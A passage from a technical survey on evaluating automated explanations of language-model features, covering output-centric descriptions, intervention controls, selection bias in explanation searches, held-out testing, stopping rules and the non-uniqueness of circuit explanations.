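In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain single features from their directions alone, and scored its explanations by their agreement with those on Neuronpedia. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish that an explanation is correct, because the published explanations were also inferred from activating text. A search scored this way would tend to converge on whichever families of explanation earlier pipelines favoured.

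### Scoring what a feature does

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a feature's effect instead of its inputs. One of its methods finds the tokens the feature promotes by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. Another amplifies the feature on 32 short prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns the tokens into a description.

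They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature. For the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one generated with the feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For neurons in a Llama model, selecting the best of several descriptions by how well they predicted activations raised the input test pass rate from 85.6% to 89.8%, but the token-based descriptions still did better on the output test. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall, and on Gemma 2 it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

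The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% the two were similar, in 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in 13% they had no clear relation. In the remaining 23%, each description gave part of the feature's meaning. For example, one feature fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which together suggested trade wars and bidding wars. A search that kept only the higher-scoring description would lose half of that explanation.

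Adding more passages to a detection test wouldn't show how a model will respond to an intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activation data don't in general determine an intervention's effect. Ordinary text produces only some of the possible activations, so two models could behave identically on all of these and still respond differently when a researcher changes the activations to values that ordinary text doesn't produce.

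In their experiments, the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in activation, correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases. A linear model fitted to the activations was correct in 17–35%, perhaps partly because it predicts no change for features that are inactive at the last token. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the model per prompt, so a search can use it to choose which output explanations to test with a full intervention.

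Interventions can mislead too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions barely changed the preference. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city. An intervention score should therefore include a control that swaps in values from other inputs.

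### The best of many scores

Even a scorer with no bias will overrate the winner of a long search. With 100 test texts and a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error of a score is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

Suppose a search tests 45 explanations, the number of rewordings in Parkhamchuk and Payne's longest example, and each has a true score of 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.04. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest measured score will be about 2.2 standard errors too high on average. The winner will therefore appear to score about 0.89.

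The overstatement is smaller if the explanations share test texts. An unusually hard set of texts lowers every score, and this shared error doesn't affect which explanation scores highest. If the errors have correlation r, the average overstatement is 2.2 × 0.04 × √(1 − r).

| Explanations tested | Independent errors | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
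| 45 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If the explanations differ in quality, part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected share as s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread in true quality and e is the part of the error that the candidates don't share. If s and e are both 0.04, the expected share is half. If the candidates are rewordings with almost identical quality, nearly all of the lead is luck.

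Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The program reused the same test items, and the researchers checked the results on 600 items it hadn't used. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, overstated its gains by up to 26 points with 16 validation items.

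Selection error also makes it harder to compare families fairly. Suppose word explanations have a true accuracy of 0.80 and 45 of them are tested, while context explanations have a true accuracy of 0.82 and only five are tested. With independent errors, the best word explanation will appear to score about 0.89 and the best context explanation about 0.86. The word family scores higher because more of its explanations were tested. Premature convergence creates this imbalance by concentrating tests on one family, which can then appear to be the best even when it isn't.

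Lucky scores may also raise the entry barrier, because a new candidate has to beat recorded scores that luck has inflated. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results were consistent with it, but they didn't isolate it from other causes. Drawing new test items at every step should prevent lock-in, but it didn't improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

### A final test on unseen text

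The remedy is to set some passages aside before the search begins and use them only after it ends. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend freezing a shortlist of candidates after a search and evaluating it on separate items. Their method repeatedly splits these items into two parts, chooses a candidate using one part and scores it on the other, then averages the results. It also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for choosing the candidate from noisy scores.

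For an explanation search, a simpler version is usually enough:

1. Freeze the best explanation from each family.
2. Score them all on the same 400 unseen passages.
3. Choose between the families using only these scores.

With three families, this takes as much scoring as 12 ordinary tests on 100 passages. At an accuracy of 0.90, the standard error falls to 0.015, and the highest score among three equally good finalists would be too high by at most about 0.013 on average. A researcher who needs a less biased estimate can score the winner once more on another set of passages.

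A small final test can remove bias on average, but a single estimate can still be wrong. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unseen items, the average bias disappeared, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about six points.

A search that picks the winner by its own scores can also discard a better candidate. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine-learning competitions in which choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain must be luck, because the same test scores decided the medals. The rest came from better entries that the agents had produced but didn't submit.

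Testing explanations on new passages removes the luck in a score but not the scorer's bias. If the final test uses the same kinds of passages and the same scorer, the context explanation that the scorer misapplies will lose again. The unseen set should therefore include weak activations, close negatives and generated texts like those of Tian and colleagues. Output explanations need an unseen set of prompts for interventions.

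### When to stop

A search should stop refining a family when its gains are no larger than the noise. When two explanations share the same test passages, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

√((q − d²)/n)

Here q is the share of passages where exactly one of them is right, d is the difference in their scores, and n is the number of passages. Suppose that, out of 100 passages, a revision corrects six and gets four wrong that were right before. Its score rises by 0.02, but the standard error is 0.032, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

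The threshold should also rise with the number of attempts. If ten revisions are all just as good as the original and their errors are independent, there is a 21% chance that at least one will seem better by at least two standard errors. Requiring 2.6 standard errors reduces this chance to about 5%. One workable rule is to pause a family when none of its last ten revisions has beaten its earlier best by that much.

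This rule should determine when to stop refining, not which wording to keep. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a revision, including statistical tests and a rule that chose the best revision on half of the test items and checked it on the other half. Over whole runs, none did better than keeping the higher-scoring version. The search can keep a wording that gained 0.02 without counting that gain as progress. Several small gains can add up to a real one, so before pausing a promising family, it is worth using a larger set of passages to compare its current best version with its best from ten tests earlier.

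The search should stop only after every family that passed the minimum score has had a fixed number of follow-up tests. With the one-in-five chance per revision assumed earlier, 14 follow-ups miss the better wording only about 4% of the time. Giving three families 14 follow-ups each takes 42 tests, which fits easily within a budget of 150 but uses most of a budget of 50. If the budget runs out first, the report should describe any family that hasn't had all its follow-ups as untested, because the search has given no reason to reject it.

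If two final explanations still have similar scores, an experiment designed to distinguish them, as described earlier, is a better use of the remaining budget than more rewording.

### What to report

Most published explanations consist of one sentence and perhaps a score. A reader can't tell from these whether the search considered any alternative. A more useful record lists every surviving rival, its share of the best explanations and the number of tests it received. For a search on the invented feature with 150 tests, the record might look like this:

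| Family | Tests | Share of best 20 | Best score in search | Score on unseen text | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 90 | 60% | 0.92 | 0.90 | Not applicable |
| Context | 40 | 40% | 0.97 | 0.95 | Not applicable |
| Output | 20 | 0% | 0.64 | 0.61 | Time expressions became likelier |

The context family scored higher than the word family with fewer than half as many tests, so extra testing can't explain its lead. If it had received only two tests and scored lower, that would have been weak evidence against it. The output explanation has a low detection score but passed the intervention test, so it belongs in the final description alongside the context explanation.

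The record should also name the proposer and the scorer, and state how the researcher chose the passages and why the search stopped. These choices can change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits weren't interchangeable.

### Several meanings or several good explanations

When two explanations remain, the feature may have two meanings, or it may have one meaning that both explanations describe well. Comparing the passages that each explanation gets right helps tell these cases apart. The table compares the invented feature with the earlier neuron that fires on cats and on court rulings, using 50 active passages for each.

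| Pair of explanations | Only the first is right | Both are right | Only the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and court rulings | 35 | 0 | 15 |
| "So far" and progress up to now | 2 | 38 | 10 |
| Two wordings of the progress account | 1 | 47 | 1 |

The cat and court explanations cover separate passages, which suggests that the feature has two meanings, so the report should give both explanations and the share of passages each one covers. The word explanation of the invented feature is mostly a special case of the context explanation. The last two explanations make almost the same predictions, so the report can use either if they also agree on passages where the feature is inactive and on sentences written to tell them apart.

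A feature may have a single meaning even when separate explanations cover different examples of it. Someone might have explained Paulo and colleagues' feature for "buffer", "buffs" and "Buffy" as having three unrelated meanings, although one string of letters accounts for all of them. A search should include a few tests of a unifying explanation before it reports several meanings. A feature with a single role can also have both an input explanation and an output explanation.

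Sometimes no available test can distinguish between two conflicting explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and enumerated its possible circuits. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They also tested other small networks, and none had exactly one valid circuit interpretation.

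*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler example. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit that contains only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that contains only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because the two are the same size. Intervening on a single part can show that a circuit is incomplete. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the real output stays at 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts correctly predicts the result of every such intervention.

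Yavuz found something similar in real language models by testing every subset of 12 selected neurons on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is "Simba" and whose final answer is "Scar". Replacing the neurons' values with those from a question about the first step often made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In one model, replacing all 12 neurons' values had this effect on 10 questions, and for 3 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the effect alone. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in a second model and 7 of 8 in a third.

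Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but the connections found only with one group of words also worked on the other groups. As a control, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. They recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports the opposite result, which suggests that researchers need to test each time whether circuits are interchangeable.

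Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on how they will be used. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control behaviour may accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But if someone removes part A from the two-part network, expecting the behaviour to disappear, part B will still produce it.
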